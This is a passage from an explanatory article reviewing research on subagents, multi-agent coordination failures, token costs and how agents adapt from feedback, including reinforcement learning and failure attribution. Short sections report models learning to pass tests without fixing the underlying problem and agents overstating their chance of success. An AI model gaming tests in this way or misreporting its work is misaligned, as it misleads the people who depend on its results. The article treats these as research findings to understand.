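| SWE-bench Verified | 100 | 71.0 / 71.0 | 59.0 / 83.0 | 59.0 / 77.0 |
| RepoZero | 150 | 40.7 / 40.0 | 26.7 / 42.7 | 38.7 / 37.3 |
| NL2Repo | 26 | 57.7 / 34.6 | 65.4 / 57.7 | 46.2 / 57.7 |
| ProgramBench | 50 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| LoopsBench | 28 | 25.0 / 21.4 | 21.4 / 7.1 | 25.0 / 25.0 |

Across all 354 tasks, subagents raised Codex's success rate by 2.3 percentage points and lowered Claude Code's by 11.9 and Kimi Code's by about 5.4. Both drops were statistically significant, but Codex's gain of eight tasks could easily be due to chance.

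On the short tasks, subagents never improved the success rate, and they greatly lowered it for Claude Code and Kimi Code. A change of a few dozen lines leaves little to divide. Li and colleagues conclude that subagents help most on long tasks, but their figures only partly support this. Over the 254 long tasks, Codex solved eight more with subagents than without, while Kimi Code solved one fewer and Claude Code 18 fewer. The gains came mainly from NL2Repo and LoopsBench, which together have only 54 tasks.

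The share of tests passed, which also gives credit for partial solutions, is better evidence. On LoopsBench, this share was 2.9 to 6.0 points higher with subagents for all three agents. Averaged over the agents, the effect of subagents rises with the size of the software to be written, from −8.3 points on RepoZero to about zero on NL2Repo, +1.2 on ProgramBench and +4.3 on LoopsBench. But nearly all of the loss on RepoZero comes from Claude Code, and the four benchmarks differ in more than size.

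Li and colleagues also point out that subagents let each agent solve some tasks it failed alone. On SWE-bench Verified, for example, Codex solved nine tasks only with subagents and another nine only without them. This is weak evidence that subagents extend what Codex can do, because each combination of agent, task and setting ran only once, and two runs without subagents would probably also have solved somewhat different tasks.

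Runs with subagents used 1.41 to 3.31 times as many tokens as runs without them, depending on the agent. Codex solved 154 tasks with subagents, using 24.1 million tokens per solved task, and 146 without them, using 7.7 million. The eight additional successes therefore took an average of about 324 million additional tokens each.

Subagents usually didn't save time either. In 14 of the 15 combinations of agent and benchmark, the average run took longer with them. In the 366 cases where an agent solved the same task with and without subagents, it was faster with them in 102. One reason is that subagents often didn't work at the same time. In the median run, two or more of them overlapped for 52.7% of the time in Claude Code, 23.9% in Codex and 15.6% in Kimi Code. In about a quarter of its runs, Codex started subagents that never overlapped.

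### What the time limit did to the comparison

In one ProgramBench task, Kimi Code had 40 minutes to rebuild seqtk, a command-line tool for processing biological sequences. Its orchestrator spent the first 17.5 minutes examining the original and writing the code that all the commands would share. It then assigned 22 commands to 20 subagents, which started within 11 seconds of one another, and waited for them all to finish.

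The orchestrator had assumed that a subagent could run for two hours. Two subagents reported back before the deadline ended the run, but the orchestrator did nothing with their results because it was still waiting for the other 18. Five of the unfinished subagents had already saved code, so the program had only some of its commands, and no agent had tested the whole program. It passed 92 of 440 tests.

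The work was divided sensibly but timed badly. Even so, 92 of 440 (21%) was one of Kimi Code's better results, as its average on ProgramBench was 1.7% with subagents and 1.5% without. Claude Code did about as badly. Both agents averaged between 38.7 and 40.1 minutes per task with or without subagents, so if the other tasks had the same 40-minute limit, almost every run used up its time. Codex averaged about 24 minutes and passed more than half the tests. The ProgramBench results for Claude Code and Kimi Code are therefore weak evidence about delegation, because both agents ran out of time with or without it.

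The time limit may have distorted other results too. An orchestrator uses time early in a run to plan and write briefs, and benefits only when the subagents' work is merged at the end. If the deadline falls before the merge, the orchestrator has used that time without getting the benefit, whereas a single agent stopped at the same moment may have a smaller program that works. Li and colleagues describe RepoZero runs that ended before the merge, and Claude Code lost 24 of its 64 RepoZero successes with subagents.

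A time limit is reasonable, since users have deadlines, and an orchestrator that plans for two hours when it has 40 minutes has made a mistake. But the results apply only to the limits in the study. More time might have helped the runs with subagents more, or helped both settings equally. Running the same tasks with several limits would answer this. Li and colleagues discuss random variation and their annotators' judgement as threats to their conclusions, but not the time limits.

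### How delegated work goes wrong

The researchers also read all 1,062 runs in which subagents were available and compared each one with the same agent's run without subagents. They found 804 coordination failures across 650 of the runs and sorted them into 28 patterns in four groups.

| Where the problem lies | Failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shared files and merging | 267 (33.2%) | Two subagents use the same temporary folder, and one replaces the other's test data |
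| Managing subagents once they have started | 233 (29.0%) | The orchestrator waits for a whole batch until the deadline passes |
| Dividing the work | 229 (28.5%) | Seventeen subagents study how a program behaves, and none builds the replacement |
| Passing on context | 75 (9.3%) | One subagent returns file permissions as a number, while another writes tests that expect text |

In Codex, 62.9% of the failures involved agents writing to the same or related files at the same time. In Claude Code, 39.8% of failures came from a badly balanced load, usually because the orchestrator started so many subagents that they used up the time for the essential work.

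Starting more subagents than the run has time for (154 failures) and stopping a subagent before it finishes (128) are both closely tied to the time limit. Together they make up 35% of the total, so a longer limit might have prevented many of these failures.

Coordination failures didn't always spoil the result. In one Codex run, a subagent overwrote a file that the orchestrator had already built and checked. The orchestrator noticed, combined the two versions and passed the official test, so the overwriting only created extra work. The failure counts leave out problems that occur when an agent works alone, such as losing track of an early decision, so they can't show whether agents fail more often when they delegate or when they work alone.

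An earlier catalogue, *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025), identified 14 ways that agent teams in general can fail. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) summarises these as problems with how the work was specified, how well the agents understood one another, and how they verified the result. Problems with shared files, the largest group in Li and colleagues' list, don't have their own group in the earlier catalogue. They matter more for coding agents because those agents all change the same program.

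### Tasks that divide and tasks that don't

Kim and colleagues, most of them at Google, compared a single agent with four kinds of team. In a centralised team, an orchestrator directs the other agents. In a decentralised team, the agents debate. A hybrid team has an orchestrator and also lets the agents debate. In an independent team, the agents work separately and the software simply joins their answers. The revised version of the study covers 260 combinations of model, team and benchmark.

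The teams' average effect was close to zero, a relative change of −0.3%, but the effect varied widely between tasks. On financial analysis, a centralised team raised the success rate from 34.9% to 63.1%. On PlanCraft, where the agent makes objects in Minecraft, the same kind of team lowered it from 56.8% to 28.2%, and an independent team lowered it to 17.0%.

In the financial tasks, one subagent could look at news and regulation, another at company filings and a third at the business's operations, each without needing the others' results. In a PlanCraft task, a single agent looked up the recipe for a stone wall, put the stone in place and made the wall. The team gave one agent the recipe and another the inventory, but only the third agent had useful work to do, because looking up the recipe took one step and every agent could already see the inventory.

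Kim and colleagues also derived a rule of thumb that adding agents tends to make results worse if a single agent already succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks, because fewer failures remain to fix while the coordination overhead stays the same. The rule correctly predicted whether the best team would beat a single agent in 15 of 16 new cases, but each case had only 20 tasks. The statistical effect behind the rule also disappears under a stricter test that they ran. Li and colleagues' results fit the rule only loosely. Codex gained most on NL2Repo, where it solved 34.6% of tasks alone, but Claude Code lost 16 points on RepoZero even though its single-agent score of 42.7% was below the threshold.

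### What separate context windows gain and lose

Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* describes a case where a separate context window should help. A customer-support agent has to diagnose a technical fault, and looking up the customer's order adds more than 2,000 tokens of purchase history to its context. A subagent could read the history instead and return the 50 to 100 tokens that matter.

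This works only if the subagent knows which tokens those are. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, make the objection precise with a theorem from information theory. Let *Y* be the right answer, *C* everything in a single agent's context, and *M* a message that another agent writes from *C*. Since *M* comes only from *C*, it can't contain more information about *Y*:

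*I*(*Y*; *C*) ≥ *I*(*Y*; *M*).

Here *I* measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. So the best possible reader of the full context does at least as well as the best possible reader of the message.

The theorem still allows delegation to help in two ways. First, a real model isn't the best possible reader and may overlook a fact in a long context. Second, a subagent may find information that was never in *C*, for example by opening web pages that wouldn't have fit in a single agent's context. Tran and Kiela's experiments don't cover this second case because their agents had no tools.

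One study compared a single agent with five kinds of team on questions that required combining several facts. The single agent and each team had the same limit on thinking tokens, the tokens a model uses to reason before it answers. With 1,000 thinking tokens, the single agent averaged 41.8% correct and the teams between 33.3% and 38.8%. With 10,000, the gap nearly closed, with the single agent at 42.6% and the best team at 42.3%. The single agent was clearly behind only at 100 tokens, a limit too small for useful reasoning.

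Tran and Kiela also damaged the context on purpose. When they replaced 70% of the tokens with random ones, a team that worked through the question in stages beat the single agent, but when they added irrelevant sentences on a similar topic, the single agent still did better. An unwanted purchase history is more like the irrelevant sentences, so this experiment gives Anthropic's example little support, although a real history can be far longer than the added text.

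Splitting information among several agents can lead to worse decisions than giving it all to one. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which four agents discussed a choice between two options, such as which candidate to hire. The facts they all had favoured the wrong option, but each agent also had separate facts that, when combined, favoured the right one. Groups running the model Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for groups running other models. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time. The experiment was designed to be hard for groups, but an orchestrator can accidentally create the same situation by giving each subagent only part of the evidence.

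### Whether several attempts catch more errors

If one agent misses a bug with probability *q*, two agents both miss it with probability

*q*² + ρ*q*(1 − *q*),

where ρ is the correlation between their misses. With *q* = 0.2 and independent agents (ρ = 0), the chance that both miss the bug is 4%. With ρ = 0.5 it is 12%, and if the agents always make the same mistakes it stays at 20%, so the second agent adds nothing but cost.

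Agents that run the same model tend to make the same choices. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents independently gave their copy of a project the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In another, Anthropic asked each agent in a group to build something impressive, and over half chose one of two kinds of program. Those with similar projects then ran into similar failures, even though they could talk to one another. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026), a mainly theoretical paper, cites shared weaknesses as a reason simply combining agents' answers can multiply errors.

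Anthropic's bug-finding experiment shows that agents can gain from searching in different places. Anthropic gave 45 agents the same request, to find security flaws in 15 open-source projects. Each agent had its own computer, and they all shared a forum. The agents reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided which were new and valid. With the model Mythos Preview, this group found 266 flaws. Agents that worked separately, each on a part of the code that Anthropic assigned to it, found 21.

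The coordinated group's advantage is smaller than it looks, partly because it used 27 million tokens while the separate agents used 6.5 million. The separate agents also had to stay in each project's core code, while the group could search anywhere, and about half of the flaws it found were outside the core code. Anthropic judges that both methods found about as many flaws per token within the core code. Both methods used many agents, so the experiment tests coordination and doesn't compare one agent with several.

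Only 12 flaws appeared on both lists, which suggests that agents with different starting points find different things. The agents in the coordinated group also built their own tools and came to specialise in particular kinds of flaw. Searching for bugs is well suited to being split among agents, because the flaws one agent finds are still valid if another agent misses some.

When agents produce competing solutions to one problem, somebody has to choose between them. Li and colleagues give an example from ProgramBench in which Codex had to rebuild the software that runs a game called Halite. The orchestrator and a subagent each wrote a version. The orchestrator then combined the subagent's map handling with its own code for communicating with players, and the resulting program passed 292 of 391 tests. Codex working alone produced a program that didn't build. But the researchers picked such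 cases because the run with subagents had gone better, so the cases show how a second attempt can help, but not how often it does.

An agent can also check work instead of repeating it. Anthropic reports that a testing subagent works well in many fields, because it needs to know what the result should do but not how it was produced. The subagent may approve everything after one or two passing tests, so Anthropic recommends telling it to run the full set and to try inputs that should fail.

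### Coordination under a fixed budget

Anthropic says a multi-agent system typically uses 3 to 10 times as many tokens as a single agent for equivalent work. Kim and colleagues estimate 1.6 to 6.2 times as many for the same performance. The extra tokens go to messages between agents and to giving several agents the same background. In one of Anthropic's tests, a planner, an implementer, a tester and a reviewer used more tokens to coordinate than to do the work. Anthropic therefore recommends dividing work by the context it needs, so that the agent that writes a feature also writes its tests.

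If a team of agents does better than a single agent but uses five times the tokens, the extra tokens alone might explain the difference. Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, tried to control for this in about 7,950 simulated conversations between customers and an airline, a shop or a phone company. The team had an orchestrator that talked to the customer, an agent that used the database and an adviser on company policy. All three shared one token budget, which was based on how much the single agent used.

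The team did worse than the single agent in 12 of the 13 valid combinations of model and company, and tied in the other. On average, it scored about 28 percentage points lower. In the two combinations where the 45% rule predicted a gain for the team, the team lost by 13 and 22 points. Without the token limit, the team at best matched the single agent, while using 5.5 times as many tokens.

But this team had a serious flaw, because the orchestrator planned without seeing the descriptions of the database tools. When it ordered a change to a record, the database agent carried out the order exactly as written only about a quarter of the time. Yang and Shi built a correction but didn't run the full experiment with it. Their result is a good reason to doubt this design but a weaker reason to doubt teams in general, especially since most of the models were small and cheap.

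Anthropic's game-building experiment shows how much coordination depends on the model. Groups of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game together, using a forum and a shared code repository. To add code, an agent proposed a change that someone then had to merge. With 80 agents, the older models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 changes, but most were never merged, often because they conflicted.

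The Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents merged most of their changes, but mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only the Sonnet 5 agents worked on shared files and still merged most of their changes. Telling the agents which teams to form, or making one of them chief executive, made little difference. All the games were bad, with confusing controls and a pace too fast for people. Anthropic didn't have a single agent build the game, so we don't know whether one would have done better or worse than the groups.

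### What the developers advise

Anthropic was an early advocate of subagents. In 2025 it reported that a research system with Claude Opus 4 directing Claude Sonnet 4 subagents did 90.2% better on complex research than Opus 4 alone, according to ToolHalla's *Single Agent vs Multi-Agent* (2026). The system used far more computation, and Tran and Kiela note that Anthropic attributes much of the advantage to this.

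In October 2026, Anthropic's *Building agents* advised business customers to merge many of their subagents back into a single agent. It says that in comparisons across several companies' systems, a single agent that loads sets of instructions, called "skills", when it needs them often gave better results than a design with subagents, and often at lower cost. One company used about a dozen specialist subagents for its customer service, which made replies slow and inconsistent in style. According to Anthropic, many companies give each department its own subagent, so the system copies the organisation chart.

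The two positions are compatible because research can consist of many separate searches, while a customer needs one consistent conversation. The newer article still recommends subagents when a full context measurably harms a single agent's work, when several tasks need fresh contexts at once, or when one agent struggles with too many tools or conflicting instructions.

Anthropic sells its models by the token, so it earns more from designs that use more tokens. Its advice to use fewer subagents runs against that interest, which makes the advice somewhat more credible. But Anthropic also benefits when customers find its platform affordable, and outsiders can't check the comparisons made inside those companies.

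In *Don't Sleep on Single-agent Systems*, written when GPT-4o was a current model, Graham Neubig of the coding-agent developer OpenHands argues for using single agents. He describes a team in which one agent finds the faulty code, another edits it and a third verifies the change. The verifier can't look for the fault itself because only the first agent has the tools for that. Summaries passed between the agents lose details, and developers have to maintain a separate prompt for each agent. Neubig proposes giving one agent a few general tools and combining the prompts. He makes an exception for agents that act for different people or have access to privileged information.

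OpenHands' own agent used the design Neubig recommended, so the post also promoted a product. The same blog later published the opposite argument for long tasks. *Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents* (Geng, 2026) presented a team of agents, built on OpenHands, that coordinate using separate copies of the code, merges and tests.

Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, argued against multi-agent systems in 2025 but now reports success with systems in which several agents contribute ideas and only one at a time changes the code. It says that groups of agents writing in parallel are still little used in practice. Li and colleagues similarly found that simultaneous writing caused most of the coordination failures in Codex.

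Developers also point to large projects that agents have completed, such as the July 2026 port of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, to the programming language Rust. Anthropic owns Bun, so it has a stake in how the port is perceived. The port can show that agents are able to do work on this scale. But nobody can tell how much dividing the work contributed, compared with the model or Bun's existing tests, without a second port by a single agent with the same model, tests and budget.

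### Conditions for delegating

The evidence supports delegation when most of these conditions hold:

- The subtasks need little from one another while the work is going on.
- There is more material than one agent can cover well in its context window.
- Each file has only one agent writing to it at a time.
- Tests or another reliable check can tell a good result from a bad one.
- The run leaves enough time and tokens to merge the parts and test the whole.

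Counting the shop's 40,000 complaints meets all these conditions because the batches are independent, no single context window could hold every complaint, and a person can check a sample of the answers. The checkout page is a poor candidate for splitting because its two speed-ups may need changes to the same file, and one agent can easily hold the relevant code in its context. Even if the speed-ups take 80% of the time and can be divided equally, two agents would be at most 1.7 times as fast as one.

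Somebody who often gives agents the same kind of task can test whether delegation helps by running a sample of tasks with and without subagents, on the same budget. The sample has to be fairly large, since even 354 tasks were too few to tell whether Codex's 2.3-point gain was real. If testing isn't worthwhile, a single agent is the safer choice for short tasks, because Li and colleagues found that subagents never raised the success rate on them and twice lowered it by 18 points or more.

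## How agents change their behaviour in the light of outcomes

A user who tests an agent with and without subagents can choose the better setting next time. The agent can respond to results too, and people call several different responses "adaptation". If the checkout page is slower than hoped, that result may change the agent's next action, its plan for the rest of the run, the notes it keeps for later runs, or the model's weights (the internal numbers that training adjusts).

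| What changes | How long the change lasts | On the checkout page |
|---|---|---|
| Next action | While the result stays in the context window | Compressing the scripts saves only 20 ms, so the agent opens the delivery code next |
| Plan | Until the run ends or the agent revises the plan again | The agent drops its work on pictures and adds a subtask for delivery dates |
| Notes | Until somebody edits or deletes them | The agent writes "also time visits that start with 'buy now'" in a file, and reads the file at the start of its next run |
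| Weights | In every later run of the trained model, for all its users | After training on thousands of slow pages, the model is more likely to measure before it changes anything |

### Actions, plans and notes

The next action can change because the harness adds each result to the prompt. *Leveraging Trajectory Graphs for Pre-Execution Error Diagnosis in Agentic LLM Systems* (2026) writes the probability of the next action as

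*P*(*A*ᵢ₊₁ | *O*₀, *A*₀, …, *O*ᵢ, *A*ᵢ),

where each *O* is an observation and each *A* an action. A different timing in *O*ᵢ can lead to different probabilities, although the weights are the same. The system in that paper also has a checker that examines an action before the agent carries it out. If the checker expects an error, the harness adds its explanation to the prompt and the model chooses again. A checker like this might stop the agent from storing delivery dates before any test fails, so the agent would be responding to a predicted result.

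A change of plan also affects the agent's behaviour through the prompt, unless the harness replaces the subtasks itself, as in ScopeAct. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) describes an analysis of about 10,000 runs in which a poorly specified plan did more harm than having no plan. An agent can therefore benefit from dropping a bad plan even before it has a better one.

Notes carry a result from one run to the next. In *Reflexion* (2023), the environment returns a score or a pass or fail, a model turns it into a written summary of what went wrong, and the harness adds the summary to the context for the next attempt. On the household tasks of ALFWorld, this raised the success rate by 22 percentage points over strong alternatives after 12 rounds. But Reflexion's agents retried the task they had just failed, whereas the agent's next job for the shop may be on a different page. A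 note such as "Storing the dates breaks the freshness test" is useful on the checkout page for as long as that test exists, but could mislead the agent anywhere else.

### Training on the final result

Reinforcement learning changes the weights θ. Let τ be a whole run, and let *R*(τ) be the reward at the end, such as 1 if the page meets its target and 0 otherwise. The model chooses action *a*ₜ after history *h*ₜ with probability π_θ(*a*ₜ | *h*ₜ). To raise the average reward *J*(θ), the training software estimates the policy gradient:

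∇*J*(θ) = E[ (*R*(τ) − *b*) · Σₜ ∇ log π_θ(*a*ₜ | *h*ₜ) ].

The term after the summation sign is the direction in which to move the weights to make action *a*ₜ more likely. The software adds up these directions over the run and multiplies the sum by the run's reward minus a baseline *b*, often the average reward. E means the average over many runs. Training therefore makes every action in a run more likely if the run's reward was above the baseline, and less likely if it was below.

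Suppose the developer runs the model eight times on the checkout page and two runs succeed. The average reward is 0.25, so each successful run has a weight of +0.75 and each failed run −0.25. Training also makes any pointless work on the pictures in a successful run more likely. This error averages out only over many runs, because pointless work is about as common in failures as in successes. Measuring first is more common in successes, so its probability rises.

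The developer could instead reward each step, for example by the number of milliseconds it saves. The formula then uses the sum of the rewards from step *t* onwards in place of *R*(τ), so an action gets no credit for savings made before it. The model also gets feedback after every change instead of once per run. But a run that saves 100 ms three times now gets a good reward even if it leaves the page at 600 ms, which misses the owner's target. The developer also has to choose a reward for every kind of step, including steps such as reading a file, whose value is hard to judge.

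*Learning from Environmental Feedback* (2026) says that earlier work on training agents relied mainly on rewards for final results and neglected the evidence that the environment's responses give about individual steps. For instance, an error message often shows which command was wrong. Deciding how much each action contributed to a result is called credit assignment. The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) calls it the central bottleneck in this kind of training. Only four of the 56 main methods the survey covers are for systems with several agents.

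### Outcomes and outcome signals

The reward *R*(τ) is an outcome signal. The owner wants real customers to get a fast page, but the training software has only a number from a timing script or a set of tests. In some systems a language model produces the reward, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) includes this arrangement in its formal account of agents.

Suppose 30% of attempts fix the page, and the tests pass 95% of those attempts and 20% of the others. Then 42.5% of all attempts pass, but about a third of these don't fix the page, and training rewards them anyway. A model may even learn to pass the tests more often without producing more fixes.

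A signal can also count good work as a failure, for example when a test checks for something the task never mentioned. *Verifying the Verifiers* warns that training on failures caused by defective tasks as if the agent had caused them corrupts what the model learns. In its system, AutoTriage, a model investigates each failure by running code and tests and reading the error logs. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the best version agreed with people's verdicts at about 0.83, while the people agreed with one another at 0.93.

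### The model's opinion of its own work

*Generalizability of Large Language Model-Based Agents* (2025), another survey, distinguishes external feedback, which comes from the environment, from internal feedback, which comes from the model criticising its own output. A timing of 780 ms is external feedback. If the agent rereads its delivery code and concludes that it looks fast, the feedback is internal.

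Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, found that models struggled to correct their reasoning without outside feedback, and that their accuracy sometimes fell when they tried. This is compatible with Reflexion's gains, because Reflexion's notes are based on feedback from the environment. Suppose a model answers 70% of questions correctly, and on review it changes 10% of its right answers to wrong ones and corrects 15% of its wrong ones. Reviewing every answer loses 7 percentage points of accuracy and gains 4.5. If a reliable test first shows which answers are wrong, the model can review only those and gain the 4.5 points without losing any.

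Those models are now old, but recent agents also misjudge their work. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, asked agents to estimate their chance of success before, during and after a task. Some agents predicted a 77% chance of success but succeeded 22% of the time. Estimates made before the task tended to separate successes from failures better than reviews made afterwards with more information, though the difference wasn't always statistically significant. Agents gave the most realistic estimates when asked to look for bugs.

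*Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026) had a supervising agent review other agents' data analyses and estimate how often repeating an analysis with slightly different but reasonable choices would give a more positive answer. The correlation between these estimates and the actual frequency was 0.34 when the data contained a real effect. It fell to 0.18 when there was no effect, so the estimates were less informative in the case where a user most needs a warning.

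One reason may be that models treat their own words differently from other people's. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) describes an experiment that presented the same wrong claim either as the model's own thought or as text from a user, a tool or a memory. The models explicitly corrected the claim 23 to 93 percentage points more often when it seemed to come from elsewhere. A harness might therefore get a better review by presenting the agent's work to the model as somebody else's.

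A model's internal activity can also predict its success better than its stated confidence does. In *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026) predicted success from the numbers models compute internally while working through a task. On three kinds of programming task, this worked better than methods based on the models' output. However, the largest model tested had only 14 billion parameters, and the method needs access to a model's internals, which customers of commercial models normally don't have.

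### Evidence that agents ignore

External evidence helps only if it changes what the agent does. *Feedback Friction* (2025) had one model attempt a problem and another, which had the right answer, comment on the attempt. The first model then tried again, and this was repeated for several rounds. Its accuracy levelled off below what it could have reached by using all the comments. Most of the remaining errors came from models failing to apply good feedback, and few came from bad feedback. The models tested, which included Claude 3.7, are well behind current ones.

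Agents with tools have shown similar problems. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* reviews a study of 120 runs in which some agents failed to take account of tool results and repeated the same action in a loop.

In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) put the complete solution to each task where the agent was likely to come across it. For terminal and programming tasks, it was a file called "solution.sh" in the agent's working folder. For AppWorld, a set of everyday jobs in simulated apps, it was a command described as returning the complete solution. The table shows, for three models, how often agents saw the solution and how often they opened, ran or requested it.

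| Benchmark | Saw the solution | Used it in any way |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | 79–81% of runs | 37–50% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 53–98% | 6–17% |
| AppWorld | Over 90% | Under 7% |

Engländer and colleagues checked whether agents had ignored the solution because they suspected a trap. They had another model read the reasoning from the runs where an agent saw the solution but did not use it. The model found no case of suspicion, and in most of these runs the agent never mentioned the solution. When the researchers put the solution in the user's prompt instead, agents used it and solved far more tasks.

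More reasoning made agents more likely to use a solution they had seen. gpt-oss-120b did so in 18% of Terminal-Bench runs at its lowest reasoning setting and 46% at its highest. Extra tools had the opposite effect. On SWE-bench Verified, agents with an added file editor solved more tasks but were less likely to use a solution they had seen. Engländer and colleagues also tried three kinds of additional training to make agents react to unexpected information, and none worked.

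They conclude that current agents use the environment to fetch information they expect, and don't revise their strategy because of what they find. The evidence doesn't support a conclusion that broad. An agent that ignores a stray file may still respond to a failed test, which it ran to learn something. Their best model on Terminal-Bench used the solution in about 63% of the runs in which it saw it, so it didn't usually ignore it there. They also tested only three models, none of them among today's strongest. The experiment does show that agents can miss important evidence they weren't looking for. The shop's agent could read the code behind the "buy now" button while searching for the delivery code and do nothing with it.

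### Which subtask caused the failure

When several agents share one result, it is harder to know what to change. If the merged checkout page fails, the orchestrator and both subagents get the same reward of 0, even if one subagent did its part perfectly. Moonshot avoided this problem in *Kimi K2.5* by training only the orchestrator.

Failure attribution means finding the agent and the step responsible for a failure, and the answer depends on how "responsible" is defined. Suppose the subagent leaves the "buy now" button out of its report, the orchestrator never times that route, and customers complain. Who&When, a benchmark published in 2025, defines the responsible step as the earliest one whose correction alone would have turned the failure into a success, which here is the subagent's report. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the point at which failure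 became inevitable, and counts a mistake as recoverable while another agent still has the job of catching it. By that definition, the decisive step is the orchestrator's incomplete check.

Both answers are useful, because the shop could require fuller reports or a better final test. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) therefore presents a benchmark of 289 cases in which experts can attribute the same failure to different steps.

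The Who&When dataset contains 184 failures. A model reads what each agent wrote and names the agent and the step at fault. It reads the whole log at once, goes through it one step at a time, or repeatedly halves the part it searches. Chen and colleagues report accuracy between 51% and 54% for the agent and only about 13% for the step. They judge that even a developer couldn't reliably find the cause in at least 21% of cases, because the logs omit what each agent received.

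Their own benchmark, TraceElephant, includes those inputs. It has 220 failed runs from three systems, and experts labelled the agent and step at fault in each. Chen and colleagues then had an agent search the records for the cause:

| What the investigating agent had | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Only the agents' outputs | 54% | 17% |
| Full records | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| Full records, and the ability to rerun steps | 66.7% | 33.3% |

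In these tests, the investigating agent also had the correct answer to the original task, which a developer with a new task usually doesn't have. Without it, accuracy with full records fell to 59.1% for identifying the agent and 26.1% for identifying the step.

Early mistakes were especially hard to trace in Magentic-One, a system with an orchestrator and a fixed team. Attribution identified the decisive step in 8% of cases when that step was in the first third of the run, and in 52% when it was in the last third. Yet most decisive steps came early, when the orchestrator planned and assigned the work. A bad decomposition may therefore be the hardest mistake for agents to learn from, because its effects appear much later and in another agent's subtask.

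Specialised training can help. *AgenTracer* reports that leading reasoning models are generally less than 10% accurate, and that its own 8-billion-parameter model beat much larger commercial ones on Who&When by up to 18%.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp object to finding causes by reading a finished log, because a log doesn't show which of the events before a failure caused it. They want researchers to restore the run to an earlier state, change only the suspected cause, and let the agent continue. In ChainSWE, which they cite, agents were given a series of bugs to fix in the same program. They fixed 58.9% when they started each repair from a correct version of the program, but only 36.5% when they inherited the results of earlier repairs. Since only the starting point differed, the gap measures the harm done by inherited mistakes.

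*Causal Agent Replay* (2026) applies this idea to single steps. It has the model choose again at one step, continues the run many times, and measures how much the chance of failure changes. Testing one step at a time can mislead when causes interact. Suppose the two speed-ups each work alone but break the page when merged. Removing either one repairs the page, so each seems entirely to blame. The method also estimates the Shapley value, which averages the effect of adding each change over every possible order. Each speed-up breaks the page only when it is added second, so each gets half the blame. So far, the method has been checked only against artificial examples with known causes.

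A benchmark can also create failures whose cause is known. *Who&When Pro* replays the beginning of a successful run, inserts one error, and lets the run continue. This produced 12,326 failed runs.

Continuing an agent's run from a saved state doesn't always reproduce what happened originally. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states from runs in which a tool sometimes failed at random, then continued the run from copies of each state. The copies always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when the tool failed 5% of the time and in 20 when it failed 20% of the time. The copies lacked the original's position in the sequence of random numbers that decided when the tool would fail, and restoring that position removed every difference. The experiment used a fixed program in place of a language model, and the final results were the same in every case,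 so it doesn't show how often faulty replays lead to wrong conclusions about real agents.

### How many results a comparison needs

Even with a reliable signal and a single agent, success and failure reveal little at a time. Suppose one plan for speeding up pages succeeds 60% of the time and another 50%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of seeing one when the plans are equally good, a developer needs about

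*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² · (0.6 · 0.4 + 0.5 · 0.5) / (0.6 − 0.5)² ≈ 385

trials of each plan. At 40 minutes per run, 770 runs one after another would take three weeks. With only ten trials of each, the worse plan would come out ahead about a quarter of the time. Large differences show up much sooner, and by the same formula about 17 trials of each are enough to tell 90% from 50%.

An agent that keeps notes can overreact to a single failure. Suppose it considers a plan equally likely to have a success rate of 60% or 50%. One failure should lower its estimate of the chance that the rate is 60% only from 50% to 44%. If the agent instead writes "this plan doesn't work" in its notes, it turns that slight evidence into a rule for every later run.

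An agent learns far more from a failure that comes with a reason. If the test shows that the delivery dates were ten minutes old, the agent needs only one run to learn why storing them failed. Good notes therefore record the reason as well as the result. Training can draw on far more runs than a shop will ever have, so it can detect small differences in success rates that no single user could.

### Whether a model with frozen weights adapts

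The model's weights are normally frozen while the owner uses the agent, so nothing in the run changes them. One view is that such a model doesn't adapt at all. Its weights already determine how likely each action is after every possible history, including histories with disappointing timings, so a result only changes the input to a fixed rule. If the owner deletes the notes and restores the old code, the next run starts exactly as the first one did.

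The other answer is that the memory is part of what adapts. *Reflexion* defines an agent's policy as its memory plus the model's parameters, so a new note changes the policy even if the weights stay the same. *Leveraging Trajectory Graphs for Pre-Execution Error Diagnosis in Agentic LLM Systems* likewise describes feedback in the prompt as adapting the agent's behaviour without further training. By this standard, an agent that times "buy now" visits because the last run missed them has adapted.

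The two answers differ only on whether "the agent" means the model alone or the model with its context, files and harness. The wider meaning suits the owner better, because she relies on the behaviour of the whole system. Even with the wider meaning, not every response to a result is an adaptation. If the agent would have taken the same next step after a timing of 380 ms as after one of 780 ms, the timing didn't affect its behaviour. Whether adapting in this sense makes a system an agent is a separate question.

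The distinction still matters when an agent learns the wrong lesson, because the owner can find and delete a bad note, but a bad habit in the weights remains until the developer retrains the model.

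## Why acting on outcomes is treated as a mark of agency

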